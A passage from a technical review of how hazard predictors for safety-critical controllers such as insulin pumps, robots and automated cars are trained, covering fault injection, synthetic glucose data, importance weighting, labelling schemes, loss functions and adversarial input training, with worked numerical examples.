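Here $G$ is blood glucose, $S$ is the rate at which glucose promotes its own removal without insulin, $I$ is the effect of insulin, $P$ is the body's own glucose production and $R$ is the glucose that arrives from a meal. Without a meal and with constant insulin, glucose settles at $P/(S+I)$, where production equals removal. With the illustrative values $P = 1.2$ mg/dL per minute, $S = 0.002$ per minute and $I = 0.008$ per minute, this level is 1.2 / 0.010 = 120 mg/dL. If a fault doubles the insulin effect to 0.016 per minute, the level falls to 1.2 / 0.018 ≈ 67 mg/dL, just inside the unsafe region.

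In this equation $P$ is constant. A real body usually releases extra glucose when its glucose level gets low, although this response is weak in many people with type 1 diabetes. Full simulators are more detailed, but their equations still matter most where real measurements are scarcest. Zhou and colleagues report that earlier work validated their simulation setup against data from a clinical trial. This is better evidence that the setup is accurate for ordinary nights than for an uncorrected overdose, since no trial would let an overdose run its course.

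The runs in both papers also leave out meals and exercise. They represent a night after dinner, so $R$ is zero throughout. This helps learning, because a model can't confuse the effect of insulin with that of food, but the predictor never trains on a rise after lunch or a fall during exercise. A snack that raises glucose by 48 mg/dL in an hour adds an average of 4 mg/dL every five minutes, and *KnowSafe* treats any five-minute rise above 3 mg/dL as implausible. A predictor with that limit built in might do badly after meals, even if it does well overnight.

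### Synthetic and augmented patient data

Another option is to take real patients' records and multiply the few low-glucose episodes in them. Two early studies, from 2021 and 2022, show what this approach could do.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep transfer learning and data augmentation improve glucose levels prediction*, used sensor data from 40 people with type 2 diabetes, with a median of 90 hours each. Only ten of them took insulin. A neural network used 30 minutes of glucose readings to predict the level 20 minutes later. The study set the limit for low glucose at 80 mg/dL instead of the usual 70 to allow for sensor error. When trained on the original data, the network caught about 77% of the lows, and about 75% of its alarms were correct.

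The researchers then enlarged the low-glucose part of the training data in four ways and left the rest unchanged:

- They repeated the existing samples.
- They added a copy of each sample with random noise in the input readings.
- They generated new samples with TimeGAN, a *generative adversarial network* for time series. Such a system consists of two networks, one that produces artificial samples and one that learns to tell them from real ones.
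- They blended pairs of samples, a technique called *mixup*.

Mixup takes two samples with inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ and outcomes $y_i$ and $y_j$, and forms

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If two histories ended at 74 and 62 mg/dL, an even blend ends at 68. Deng and colleagues mixed only lows with lows, so every blend is also below 80 and keeps the correct label. For the same reason, no blend can be lower than the lowest recorded episode. If nobody in the data dropped to 45, mixup won't supply an example.

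The parameter $\alpha$ sets the distribution of $\lambda$, and so how much the blends differ from the original samples. With $\alpha = 2$, most values of $\lambda$ are near the middle, so the blends tend to be even, while $\alpha = 0.4$ favours values near 0 or 1, which almost reproduce one of the originals. Samples with $\alpha = 0.4$ should therefore be closer to the real data, although Deng and colleagues describe those with $\alpha = 2$ as closer. Their finding that $\alpha = 2$ gave steadier results across forecast lengths may still hold, but it needs another explanation.

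Repeating samples helped only slightly. With the synthetic samples, the network caught between 80% and 96% of the lows, depending on the method, but precision fell. It's hard to tell how much of this is better prediction, because raising the original network's alarm limit from 80 to 85 mg/dL would also catch more lows and cause more false alarms, without any new data. Augmentation would be a real gain only if it improved on that trade-off.

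For each patient, Noguer and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to turn random numbers into a whole day of 288 glucose values, one for every five minutes. They then trained a classifier to predict, from the readings between 5 p.m. and 10 p.m., whether the patient would have low glucose that night. A night counted as low if three readings in a row were below 70 mg/dL between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The researchers excluded four of the sixteen patients because they had fewer than five such nights.

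They tried between 500 and 5,000 synthetic days per patient and tested the classifier only on real nights. Using more than 1,500 synthetic days brought little further gain. With 5,000, the median false negative rate fell from 59.6% to 30.7%, while the median false positive rate rose from 17.8% to 20.7%. The classifier got better at detecting low nights for all twelve patients. For six of them the false positive rate also fell, and moving an alarm threshold can't improve both rates at once. In this respect, the result is stronger than Deng and colleagues'.

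Two limitations call for caution. The first patient in the table had only six low nights out of 85, so detecting or missing one of them changes that patient's detection rate by about 17 percentage points. Noguer and colleagues also do not say whether they excluded the test nights from the generator's training data. If they included them, the synthetic days could carry information about the test nights into the classifier's training, which would inflate the results.

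The synthetic days did not always match the real ones. The researchers accepted a patient's synthetic data if a statistical test found no significant difference from the real data, but with few patients or few days such a test can easily miss a real difference. One patient from the Ohio group had glucose below 54 mg/dL for 0.3% of the time in the real data and 4.4% in the synthetic data. The extra lows may help a classifier, but they misrepresent how often this patient's glucose falls that far.

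The synthetic lows can help a predictor recognise the glucose pattern that comes before an ordinary low. But neither study gave the model insulin doses, so the synthetic lows can't correct a model that is wrong about the effect of insulin or show what happens when a pump fails. An engineer still needs traces with faulty doses to model their effect.

### Failures collected by acting

The simplest way to get hazardous data is to let the machine fail, provided that failure does little damage. For *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017), Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta flew a small drone into objects 11,500 times. They used the camera images from the start of each flight as examples of safe flying and those from just before the collision as examples of danger. The data come from real flights, so they contain no simulation errors. But the drone flew in random directions until it hit something, so the crashes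 show what an approaching obstacle looks like and very little about how a competent pilot or a working controller comes to fail.

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) collected failures in a first phase of training so that a robot would have fewer of them later. They used reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards by trial and error. In the first phase, the controller practised an easier task where failures were tolerable. The researchers suggested using a simulation, a slow-moving robot or a setting with a human present. They also trained a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the risk of a later failure from the current state and control action. In the second phase, the critic blocked risky actions while the controller learned a harder task.

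The only label the critic needs is whether a state counts as a failure, such as a robot on the ground. In the notation used here, its estimate $Q$ should satisfy

$$Q(x_t, u_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_t \in \mathcal{X}_h \\ \gamma\, E\left[Q(x_{t+1}, u_{t+1})\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $E$ is the expected value and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant failures count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain failure three steps ahead gives 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

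The estimate depends on $u_{t+1}$, the controller's next action, and therefore on which controller collected the data. Suppose a robot near a ledge takes a careful step. It then falls 40% of the time under an untrained controller and 2% of the time under a careful one. If half of the data comes from each controller, the critic learns a risk of 21% for the step (ignoring $\gamma$). A filter with a limit of 20% then blocks the step, even though a careful controller could take it safely. Srinivasan and colleagues describe such a critic as too pessimistic. But data from careful controllers alone would contain too few failures.

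One solution is to collect the critic's data with a controller whose actions the critic already filters. Among the allowed actions, the controller takes those with an estimated risk just below the limit, because they give the most information about where the boundary is. The critic trains on recent runs of this kind, while the controller can also learn from older ones.

The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks. In a navigation task with two lava pits, the controller fell into one about 1% of the time during the second phase. A four-legged robot that had practiced running at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4 m/s, and roughly three times as often without the critic. A robot hand rotating a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but performed worse than it did without the critic. These rates count only failures in the second phase,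 so they leave out the falls and drops used to train the critic, which are harmless in simulation but could do damage on a real robot.

The paper's safety proof assumes that the first phase covers every state and action that occurs in the second. It also assumes that a safe action always exists, which isn't true for a vehicle already too close to an obstacle to turn away.

Despite its pessimism, this critic can also underestimate risk when used as a hazard predictor, because it assumes that careful actions will follow. A predictor that monitors a broken controller has to expect further bad actions. If a fault makes a pump give excessive doses for two hours, the first may be harmless as long as the next ones are normal, so the critic could fail to flag it. Traces from fault injection suit this purpose better because they include the rest of the fault.

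Researchers can't use these methods on patients, because severely low blood glucose can kill, whereas a crashed drone can be repaired. Zhou and colleagues decided against testing their corrections on patients for this reason. Researchers do deliberately lower people's glucose in supervised experiments called clamps. The sensor error behind the 80 mg/dL limit in the study by Deng and colleagues comes from one of these experiments. But staff control the glucose level throughout a clamp, so it can't show what happens when an insulin pump keeps overdosing someone who is asleep.

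### Oversampling rare events and correcting for it

Even a simulation can be slow to produce failures if they occur as rarely as in reality. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the "curse of rarity" in automated driving, where crashes are so infrequent that nearly all simulated traffic contains no information about them. Feng and colleagues (2023, *Nature*) trained the vehicles around the automated car to behave dangerously at the few moments when this could lead to a crash, and left their behavior unchanged the rest of the time. This makes crashes common in the simulation, so the researchers need a way to calculate how common they would be on the road.

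The correction is *importance weighting*. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ in real operation and $q(\tau)$ its probability in the simulation or training set. Each trajectory gets the weight

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

and for any quantity $f$, such as the number of false alarms,

$$E_p\left[f(\tau)\right] = E_q\left[w(\tau) f(\tau)\right]$$

as long as $q(\tau)$ is above zero wherever $p(\tau)$ is. The weighted average over the distorted data then equals the plain average over real operation.

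Suppose hazards occur in 1% of real drives but make up 50% of the training set, and the trajectories within each group are otherwise typical. Each hazardous trajectory then gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.02, and each normal one gets 0.99 / 0.50 = 1.98. In a set of 1,000 trajectories, the 500 hazardous ones count as 10 and the 500 normal ones as 990, which restores the real proportions.

The weights can greatly change a predictor's estimated precision. Suppose a predictor misses 10% of the hazards and raises a false alarm in 4% of the normal cases. On the balanced set, it gives 450 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so its precision is 96%. With the weights, the correct alarms count as 450 × 0.02 = 9 and the false ones as 20 × 1.98 = 39.6, so its precision on the road would be 9 / 48.6, or about 19%. The weights don't change the false negative and false positive rates, because every case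 within a group has the same weight.

This affects the artificial pancreas as well. In the 2021 paper, Zhou and colleagues took classifiers trained on runs with injected faults and tested them on runs without faults. The classifiers lost at least 48.9% of their F1 score, which combines precision with the share of hazards caught. Hazards are presumably rarer in runs without faults, which lowers precision even if both error rates stay the same, so part of the drop may not mean the classifiers got worse.

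Oversampling hazards is still useful because it provides more of them for training and testing. A random sample of 1,000 drives would contain about ten hazards. A false negative rate of 10% measured on ten hazards has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be of much use. With 500 hazards, the standard error is 1.3 points.

An engineer can apply the weights during training too, but then the 500 hazards have only 1% of the influence on the model, as ten unweighted ones would. The model gains variety without extra emphasis. If missed hazards are much worse than false alarms, the engineer may want the emphasis and can leave the weights out. In that case the model's probabilities come out too high and need a correction afterwards. For a model that outputs the probability $s$ after training on the balanced set, the corrected value is

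$$\frac{0.02\,s}{0.02\,s + 1.98\,(1-s)}$$

An output of 90% becomes about 8%, and only an output of 99% becomes 50%.

Weights vary more when a simulation changes the probabilities of individual actions rather than only the share of hazards. Each step then has a ratio of its real probability to its simulated one, and the weight of a run is the product of these ratios. Suppose another car cuts in with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step on the road, and the simulation raises this to 1 in 10 at every step. A step with a cut-in has a ratio of 0.001, and a step without one has a ratio of 0.9999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11. Over 100 steps, a run without any cut-in has a weight of about 37,000. Such runs make up 99% of real driving but only about 1 in 38,000 simulated runs, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the simulation happens to produce one. Raising the probability only at a few critical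 steps, as Feng and colleagues do, keeps most of the ratios at 1.

The formula also requires the real probabilities, which traffic records can supply for cut-ins. For insulin pumps, calculating them would require data on how often each fault occurs, how long it lasts and at what glucose level it starts. The grid in *KnowSafe* makes 37.1% of runs hazardous. If the true share were 1%, the weights would be about 0.027 for hazardous runs and 1.57 for the others. These weights would correct only the overall share of hazardous runs, leaving frozen readings and maximum doses in the grid's proportions rather than those of real life. If the training set has no examples of a kind of hazard, as with low glucose after exercise here, $q$ is zero and weighting cannot correct for the omission.

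## Labels and loss functions for mixed data

To learn from a trace, a model needs a target for each example and a *loss function*, a formula that turns its errors into a single number that training tries to reduce. A state predictor's targets are already in the trace, because it learns to forecast the next reading. A classifier needs someone to label its examples as hazardous or normal, and a label can apply to a whole trace, a stretch of time or a single control action.

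### One trace, four labels

Suppose a simulated night lasts 150 five-minute cycles. A fault makes the pump deliver too much insulin from cycle 60 to 71. Glucose drops below 70 mg/dL at cycle 96, three hours after the fault began, and stays there. The predictor raises one alarm, at cycle 20. The table shows how the 96 cycles before the crossing count under four kinds of label.

| What gets the label "hazardous" | Hazardous cycles | Alarm at cycle 20 | Missed cycles |
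|---|---|---|---|
| The whole trace | one label for the run | correct | none |
| Any cycle with a hazard in the next two hours | 72–95 | false | 24 |
| Any control action with a hazard later in the run | 0–95 | correct | 95 |
| Any control action that the fault changed | 60–71 | false | 12 |

With the whole-trace label, the predictor gets a perfect score even though its alarm came more than three hours before anything went wrong. *KnowSafe* (Zhou et al.) uses this label to test its forecasts. The label would be a poor training signal for a classifier because it doesn't show which of the 150 cycles were dangerous.

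The window label makes an alarm's correctness depend on its timing, so the alarm at cycle 20 becomes an error. But a two-hour window is too short here, because all twelve overdoses come more than two hours before the crossing and are therefore labeled normal. A classifier trained on these labels could learn that an overdose is harmless. A three-hour window would include the overdoses.

The classifiers in the 2021 paper by Zhou and colleagues were trained on the third kind of label, which marks an action as unsafe if any hazard follows before the end of the run. This marks the overdoses as unsafe, but also the 60 correct doses before the fault. Nothing in those first 60 cycles distinguishes this night from one without a fault, so nearly identical states and actions appear in the training set with both labels. For these, a classifier can at best output roughly the share of such runs that became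 hazardous, which was 33.9% overall on one of the simulators. The paper's test by moment is stricter, so even a classifier that reproduced its training labels exactly would produce false positives unless the test's tolerance window were as long as the run.

The paper's formal definition of an unsafe action is narrower than the label because it requires the hazard to occur while the action can still affect the system. For insulin, that period is only a matter of hours, so the definition would exclude most of the doses early in the night. A dose can meet this definition without having caused the hazard.

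Fault injection makes the fourth label possible, since the engineer knows which commands the fault changed. However, most of the faulty runs in *KnowSafe* ended safely, so a classifier trained on this label would raise many alarms about harmless faults. An engineer could combine the last two labels and mark an action as hazardous only if the fault changed it and a hazard followed.

Another option is to leave doubtful cases unlabelled. In *BarrierFormer*, Chauhan and Garg (2026) train a robot controller together with a network that scores how safe each observation is. They label an observation unsafe if it occurs during a collision, and safe if there is no collision in the next 32 steps. They leave observations shortly before a collision unlabelled, because the robot might still have avoided it by acting differently. On the glucose trace, this rule would leave cycles 64 to 95 unlabelled and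 mark the first four overdoses as safe. The look-ahead has to match the speed of the system, and 32 five-minute steps are too few here.

### From a glucose reading to a risk

Every label also depends on where the unsafe region begins. *KnowSafe* uses the plain limits of 70 and 180 mg/dL. The 2021 paper by Zhou and colleagues instead starts from a risk function taken from earlier diabetes research:

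$$\text{risk}(G) = 10\left(1.509\left[(\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\right]\right)^2$$

where $G$ is blood glucose in mg/dL. For a reading of 50, the logarithm is 3.912 and raising it to the power 1.084 gives 4.387. Subtracting 5.381 leaves −0.994, and multiplying by 1.509 gives −1.500. The square is 2.25, so the risk is 22.5.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | 45 | 50 | 70 | 112.5 | 180 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
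| Risk | 28.7 | 22.5 | 7.8 | 0 | 7.7 | 22.4 |

The logarithm puts low and high glucose on a common scale. The risk is almost the same at 70 mg/dL as at 180, and almost the same at 50 as at 250, although 250 is more than twice as far from the point of zero risk as 50 is. Unlike the plain limits, the function also measures severity, giving a risk of 8.2 at 69 mg/dL and 28.7 at 45.

Zhou and colleagues average the risk over a window of, for example, one hour, separately for readings below and above the zero point. This gives a low index and a high index. They label the window hazardous if the low index exceeds 5 or the high index exceeds 9, and the index is still rising.

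If glucose were constant for an hour, these thresholds would correspond to about 77 and 187 mg/dL. The risk-index label is therefore stricter than *KnowSafe*'s about low glucose and slightly more lenient about high glucose. The averaging and the second condition cause further differences:

- Glucose slides evenly from 78 to 72 mg/dL in an hour. The low index is about 5.7 and rising, so the window is hazardous, but glucose never leaves *KnowSafe*'s limits.
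- Glucose has been steady at 68 for over an hour. It is outside *KnowSafe*'s limits, but the index has stopped rising at 8.7, so the window no longer counts as hazardous.
- A noisy sensor gives one reading of 69 among eleven readings of 85. The low index is only 3.2. If the plain limits were applied to the sensor readings, this one value would make the whole trace hazardous.

The plain limits suit a state predictor because a program can check each forecast value against them. The index is less sensitive to noise but gives a less exact starting time for the hazard. The two papers label hazards differently, so their error rates aren't directly comparable. On the Glucosym simulator, 33.9% of runs were hazardous in the 2021 paper and 36.6% in *KnowSafe*, though the starting glucose values also differed.

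### Why a low average error can hide hazards

Suppose a state predictor makes forecasts for 1,000 windows, of which 990 are normal and 10 hazardous. It is off by 5 mg/dL in each normal window and by 30 in each hazardous one. The usual summary is the root mean square error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{990 \cdot 5^2 + 10 \cdot 30^2}{1000}} = \sqrt{33.75} \approx 5.8 \text{ mg/dL}$$

This is barely worse than the 5.0 of a model that is off by 5 everywhere. But an error of 30 can mean a forecast of 95 when glucose is about to reach 65, so the first model could miss all ten hazards. A second model that is off by 6 in the normal windows and by only 5 in the hazardous ones has a root mean square error of 6.0, so training that minimises the average would select the first model.

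The remedy is to average the two groups separately and then combine them:

$$L = \frac{\lambda_N}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} e_i^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} e_i^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the error in window $i$, $\mathcal{N}$ and $\mathcal{H}$ are the sets of normal and hazardous windows, and $\lambda_N$ and $\lambda_H$ are their weights. With both weights at 0.5, the loss is 462.5 for the first model and 30.5 for the second. Each hazardous window now counts as much as 99 normal ones.

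Giving hazardous windows more weight causes more false alarms when the same history can lead to either a hazardous or a normal outcome. Suppose 100 windows look identical up to the present, and glucose then goes to 100 mg/dL in 90 of them and to 60 in the other ten. A model trained on plain squared error forecasts the average, 96, and raises no alarm. If each hazardous window counts 99 times, the forecast drops to about 63, and the predictor raises an alarm in all 100 windows, 90 of them false. It would still raise an alarm in every window if only three of the 100 ended at 60.

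With ten hazards in 100, the alarm appears once the weight exceeds 27. The weight should depend on how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm, so hazards making up 1% of the data doesn't by itself justify a weight of 99. False alarms can do harm when the system acts on them. In the 2021 experiments, needless corrections after the decision tree's false alarms caused 227 new hazards.

Weighting can also apply to the variables instead of the cases. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a state predictor on a squared error that gives more weight to the variables in the safety limits. If the limits have the form $\bar{h}_i(x) + b_i \le 0$, the weight of variable $j$ is

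$$w_j = \prod_i \left(\frac{\left|\partial \bar{h}_i / \partial x_j\right|}{|b_i|} + 1\right)$$

They call this a heuristic and accept that it may increase the overall error, but report that it lets them verify safety more often. Without rescaling, it would do little for the artificial pancreas, because limits of 70 and 180 mg/dL give glucose a weight of (1/70 + 1)(1/180 + 1) ≈ 1.02, compared with 1 for insulin on board. For fixed limits like these, the weight is also the same in every state, so rare hazardous windows get no extra influence.

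### Learning thresholds from hazardous traces

The main monitor in the 2021 paper avoids most of this balancing because it learns only a few thresholds, in rules written by experts. One rule, slightly simplified, treats an increase in insulin as unsafe if glucose is below target and falling, and insulin on board is above a threshold $\beta$. The monitor learns $\beta$ from the hazardous traces.

For each hazardous trace, the *margin* is

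$$r = \mu - \beta$$

where $\mu$ is the insulin on board at the moment of the unsafe increase. If $r$ is negative, the rule misses that trace. If $r$ is large, $\beta$ is lower than it needs to be, and the rule blocks harmless doses too. Zhou and colleagues minimise the average of

$$\text{loss}(r) = e^{-r} + r - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2r}}$$

and also require $r \ge 0$ for every hazardous trace.

| Margin $r$ | −5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
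|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 143 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 4.0 |

Unlike squared error, which treats the two sides alike, this loss rises exponentially on the negative side and almost linearly on the positive side. A violation of 1 therefore gives more than three times the loss of a slack of 1, and the difference grows quickly as both get larger.

Suppose the insulin on board in three hazardous traces was 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 units. Squared error is lowest at $\beta = 2.5$, the average, but the rule would then miss the first trace. The loss above is lowest at about 1.97, just below the smallest value, so the rule catches all three traces.

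For a single trace, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.5 in the variable's own units, so the practical effect depends on the variable. A margin of 0.5 mg/dL of glucose is negligible, but half a unit of insulin would lower glucose by 20 mg/dL, at the 40 mg/dL per unit assumed in the earlier meal example. Measuring the same quantity in different units would therefore change the learned rule.

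Normal traces don't appear in this sum. The method relies on a tight threshold instead, since a higher $\beta$ flags fewer normal doses. This makes it sensitive to a single wrong label. If a fourth trace had 0.5 units on board and became hazardous for some other reason, the requirement $r \ge 0$ would force $\beta$ down to 0.5 or less, and the rule would raise many more false alarms. Such traces probably exist, because some hazards in the 2021 runs occurred before the fault.

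### Penalising implausible forecasts

*KnowSafe* trains a neural network to forecast whole sequences of states, which gives it far more freedom than a rule with one threshold. It could fit the training data well and still produce a forecast that no patient's body would follow. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a penalty for implausible changes:

$$L = \eta\, D(X, \hat{X}) + (1 - \eta) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i\, D(\bar{s}_{t+i},\, \hat{s}_{t+i+1})$$

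The first term is the ordinary forecast error, where $D$ can be, for example, the mean squared error. In the second term, $\hat{s}_{t+i+1}$ is the forecast for the next step, which can include rates of change, and $\bar{s}_{t+i}$ is the closest value the system could plausibly reach in one step. The switch $\omega_i$ is 0 if the forecast is plausible and 1 otherwise. The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and Zhou and colleagues tuned it by hand.

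The penalty needs no hazard labels, so it applies to both normal and hazardous traces. It should help most where data are scarce or noisy, because it rules out sudden jumps that the network might otherwise learn from a few odd readings.

It could also damp the forecast of a fall that really is rapid. *KnowSafe* gives a plausible range of −5 to +3 mg/dL per five minutes for planning the return to safety, and no separate range for the forecasts. Suppose the same range applies, glucose is at 77, and an overdose brings it to 69 in the next cycle. The lowest plausible value is 72. With $\eta = 0.5$, the forecast $f$ that minimises the loss is the one that minimises

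$$0.5\,(f - 69)^2 + 0.5\,(f - 72)^2$$

which is 70.5. The true value is in the unsafe region and the forecast is not, so the predictor raises no alarm for that cycle. A smaller $\eta$ would bring the forecast closer to 72.

This is an inference from the formula, and the reported results neither confirm it nor rule it out. The short-range forecasts missed no hazardous trace in simulation, so any damping was too weak to hide a hazard completely. But the test scores whole traces, so an alarm that comes a cycle or two late still counts as correct. The simulated nights also included no exercise, which can speed up a fall.

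An engineer could avoid this problem by setting the range from the hazardous traces, which contain the steepest falls. *KnowSafe* allows the range to come from past data. Another option would be to penalise only implausible movements away from danger, since a forecast that falls too fast causes at worst a false alarm.

### Separating safe from failed observations

Glucose limits are easy to write down, but a robot that works from camera images has no single measurement that shows whether it has spilled something. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter for a robot arm that handles an open bag of sweets. They recorded 1,000 trajectories of random actions, 150 demonstrations without a spill and 150 with one, then marked by hand which observations showed a failure.

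From these labels they trained a network $\ell$ that gives each latent state $z$ a score, positive for safe and negative for failed. Its loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}} \sum_{\text{safe}} \max(0,\ \delta - \ell(z)) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}} \sum_{\text{failed}} \max(0,\ \delta + \ell(z))$$

where $\delta$ is a positive margin. With $\delta = 0.5$, a safe observation with a score of 0.8 costs nothing, and one with a score of 0.2 costs 0.3. A failed observation with a score of 0.2 costs 0.7. Without the margin, the network could reach a loss of zero by giving every observation a score of zero.

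The separate averages handle class imbalance the same way the weighted loss above does. A network that gives every observation a score of 0.5 has a loss of 1, however rare the failures are. With a single average over 990 safe and 10 failed observations, the same useless network would have a loss of only 0.01. Chauhan and Garg use the same kind of loss and add an adjustable weight for each group.

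The loss is flat beyond the margin, so a score well above $\delta$ gives little information about how close a failure is. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that keeps the slope of the score between safe and failed examples close to a set value. The score then changes more gradually, which makes it a better starting point for predicting future failures.

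### From "failed now" to "bound to fail"

A network trained this way recognises a failure only once it is visible. To make it predictive, Nakamura and colleagues use a *value function* $V$, which satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_u V(z')\right\}$$

where $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after control action $u$. The value is the lowest score that the robot will reach from $z$ if it always takes the best available action. If it is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

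A block might have four possible positions, with a score of 1 when it is upright, 0.5 when it starts to tip, 0.2 when it tips further, and −1 when it lies on the table. Once the block starts to tip, nothing can stop it from falling, so both tipping positions have a value of −1, the same as the fallen one. The upright block has a value of 1 as long as an available action keeps it standing. The classifier therefore treats the first tipping position as safe, with a score of 0.5, while the value function treats it as unsafe.

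In one simulated example, a robot arm knocked over two blocks. The value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

Nakamura and colleagues find $V$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so this stage needs no further real failures. For the training to converge, they use a discounted version:

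$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_u V(z')\right\}$$

with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The discount limits how far ahead the function can detect a failure. If the score is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 afterwards, the value $k$ steps before the failure is $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is −0.06 at six steps and +0.04 at seven, so a robot that will certainly fail in seven steps still appears safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value turns positive only at 69 steps. Raising the alarm threshold also helps. Nakamura and colleagues set theirs at 0.3 on the real robot, which in the example with $\gamma = 0.9$ would extend the warning from six steps to nine.

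They also compared this training target with the one Srinivasan and colleagues used for their safety critic, which estimates the probability of a later failure. Both filters used the same world model and failure classifier, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the target. The task was to lift a block from between two others without knocking either over, and they ran it 50 times for each setting.

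| Filter | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0% |
| Failure probability, limit 0.1 | 28% | 4% |
| Failure probability, limit 0.05 | 22% | 70% |
| Value function | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 20% and 28% is four runs and could be chance. The stronger result is that the value function reduced failures and still let the robot finish, but the probability estimate came close to that failure rate only at a limit that blocked most runs.

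Because the formula takes a maximum, the value function measures safety under the best possible future actions. Like the safety critic, it therefore overestimates safety when the controller stays faulty. In the glucose trace, the value would stay positive after the first overdose at cycle 60 for as long as stopping the pump could still keep glucose above 70 mg/dL. By the time it turned negative, the insulin already in the body would be enough to cause the hazard, so an alarm would come too late for the pump to prevent it.

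## Training against disturbed inputs

Fault injection produces training data on how a patient or machine responds to wrong control actions. But the predictor still trains on the true glucose values, so this doesn't prepare it for errors in its input.

Suppose glucose is at 76 mg/dL and will fall by 10 in the next half hour, but a failing sensor reads 96. A predictor that has learned the effect of insulin perfectly will forecast 86 instead of 66 and raise no alarm. Adding more overdoses to the training set would not help, because the predictor already models insulin correctly and the error comes from the sensor reading.

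Training on disturbed inputs means changing the readings while keeping the correct labels. It can't restore information that the input lacks. Suppose a reading of 96 sometimes comes from a patient at 96 and sometimes from a patient at 76 with a bad sensor. If nothing else in the input distinguishes the two, training can only determine how much risk to accept. Some of the gain in robustness therefore comes from raising more alarms.

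### The worst small change

Madry and colleagues put perturbation training in the form of a min-max problem in 2018:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{|\delta_{ij}| \le \epsilon} \; J(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x_i$ is the input of example $i$, $y_i$ is its correct answer and $J$ is the loss. The change $\delta_i$ may move each component $j$ of $x_i$ by at most $\epsilon$. The inner maximization searches for the most harmful change, and the outer minimization trains the model on the result in the ordinary way.

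The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) does the search in one step. It calculates how the loss responds to each input and moves every input by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Take a classifier with two inputs, glucose $x_1$ and insulin on board $x_2$, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Its hazard score is

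$$z = -2x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$$

and it raises an alarm when $z$ is above zero, which corresponds to a hazard probability above 50%. A patient with $x_1 = -0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.3$ is heading for low glucose. The score is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, or a probability of 69%, so the alarm is on.

FGSM raises the loss by lowering the score, so it increases $x_1$ and decreases $x_2$. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the input becomes (−0.2, 0.0) and the score drops to −0.1, which turns the alarm off. If one standard deviation of glucose is 30 mg/dL, the reading moved by only 9 mg/dL.

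One training step on this disturbed input, with the label "hazard" and a learning rate of 1, changes the score to about $-2.1x_1 + x_2 + 0.03$. The input now scores 0.45, which triggers the alarm again. But most of the improvement came from the constant, which rose from −0.5 to 0.03. A patient with average glucose and average insulin used to score −0.5 and now scores 0.03, which is a false alarm. Training on normal examples lowers the constant again, so the final model is a compromise between fitting the disturbed inputs and fitting the normal ones.

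For a linear score, one step finds the exact worst case. The slope of a neural network's loss changes as the input moves, so the usual method takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any input beyond the limit back to it. The whole procedure is called *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The background section of *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) credits the 2018 work with showing that PGD produces much stronger attacks than a single FGSM step. PGD also takes more computation, since ten steps need ten gradient calculations for each example before the model trains on it.

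### Training a forecaster this way

The same procedure works for a state predictor, with the forecast error as the loss. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) trained a neural network on ordinary data, searched for the most harmful inputs, and trained it further on those inputs with the true outcomes as targets. Their data covered electricity use, traffic, river flow and daily births.

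They replaced the limit $\epsilon$ with a more practical one. An attack may be any size as long as it doesn't set off a separate detector, so the search for an attack stops just before the detector would raise an alarm. An engineer can then derive the limit from the number of false alarms that operators will tolerate. On the electricity data, the detector's threshold allowed four or five false alarms a month.

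For the electricity data the paper gives no attacked error for the original model. The other three data sets allow a comparison (average absolute error, in each data set's own units):

| Data | Before, clean | Before, attacked | After, clean | After, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
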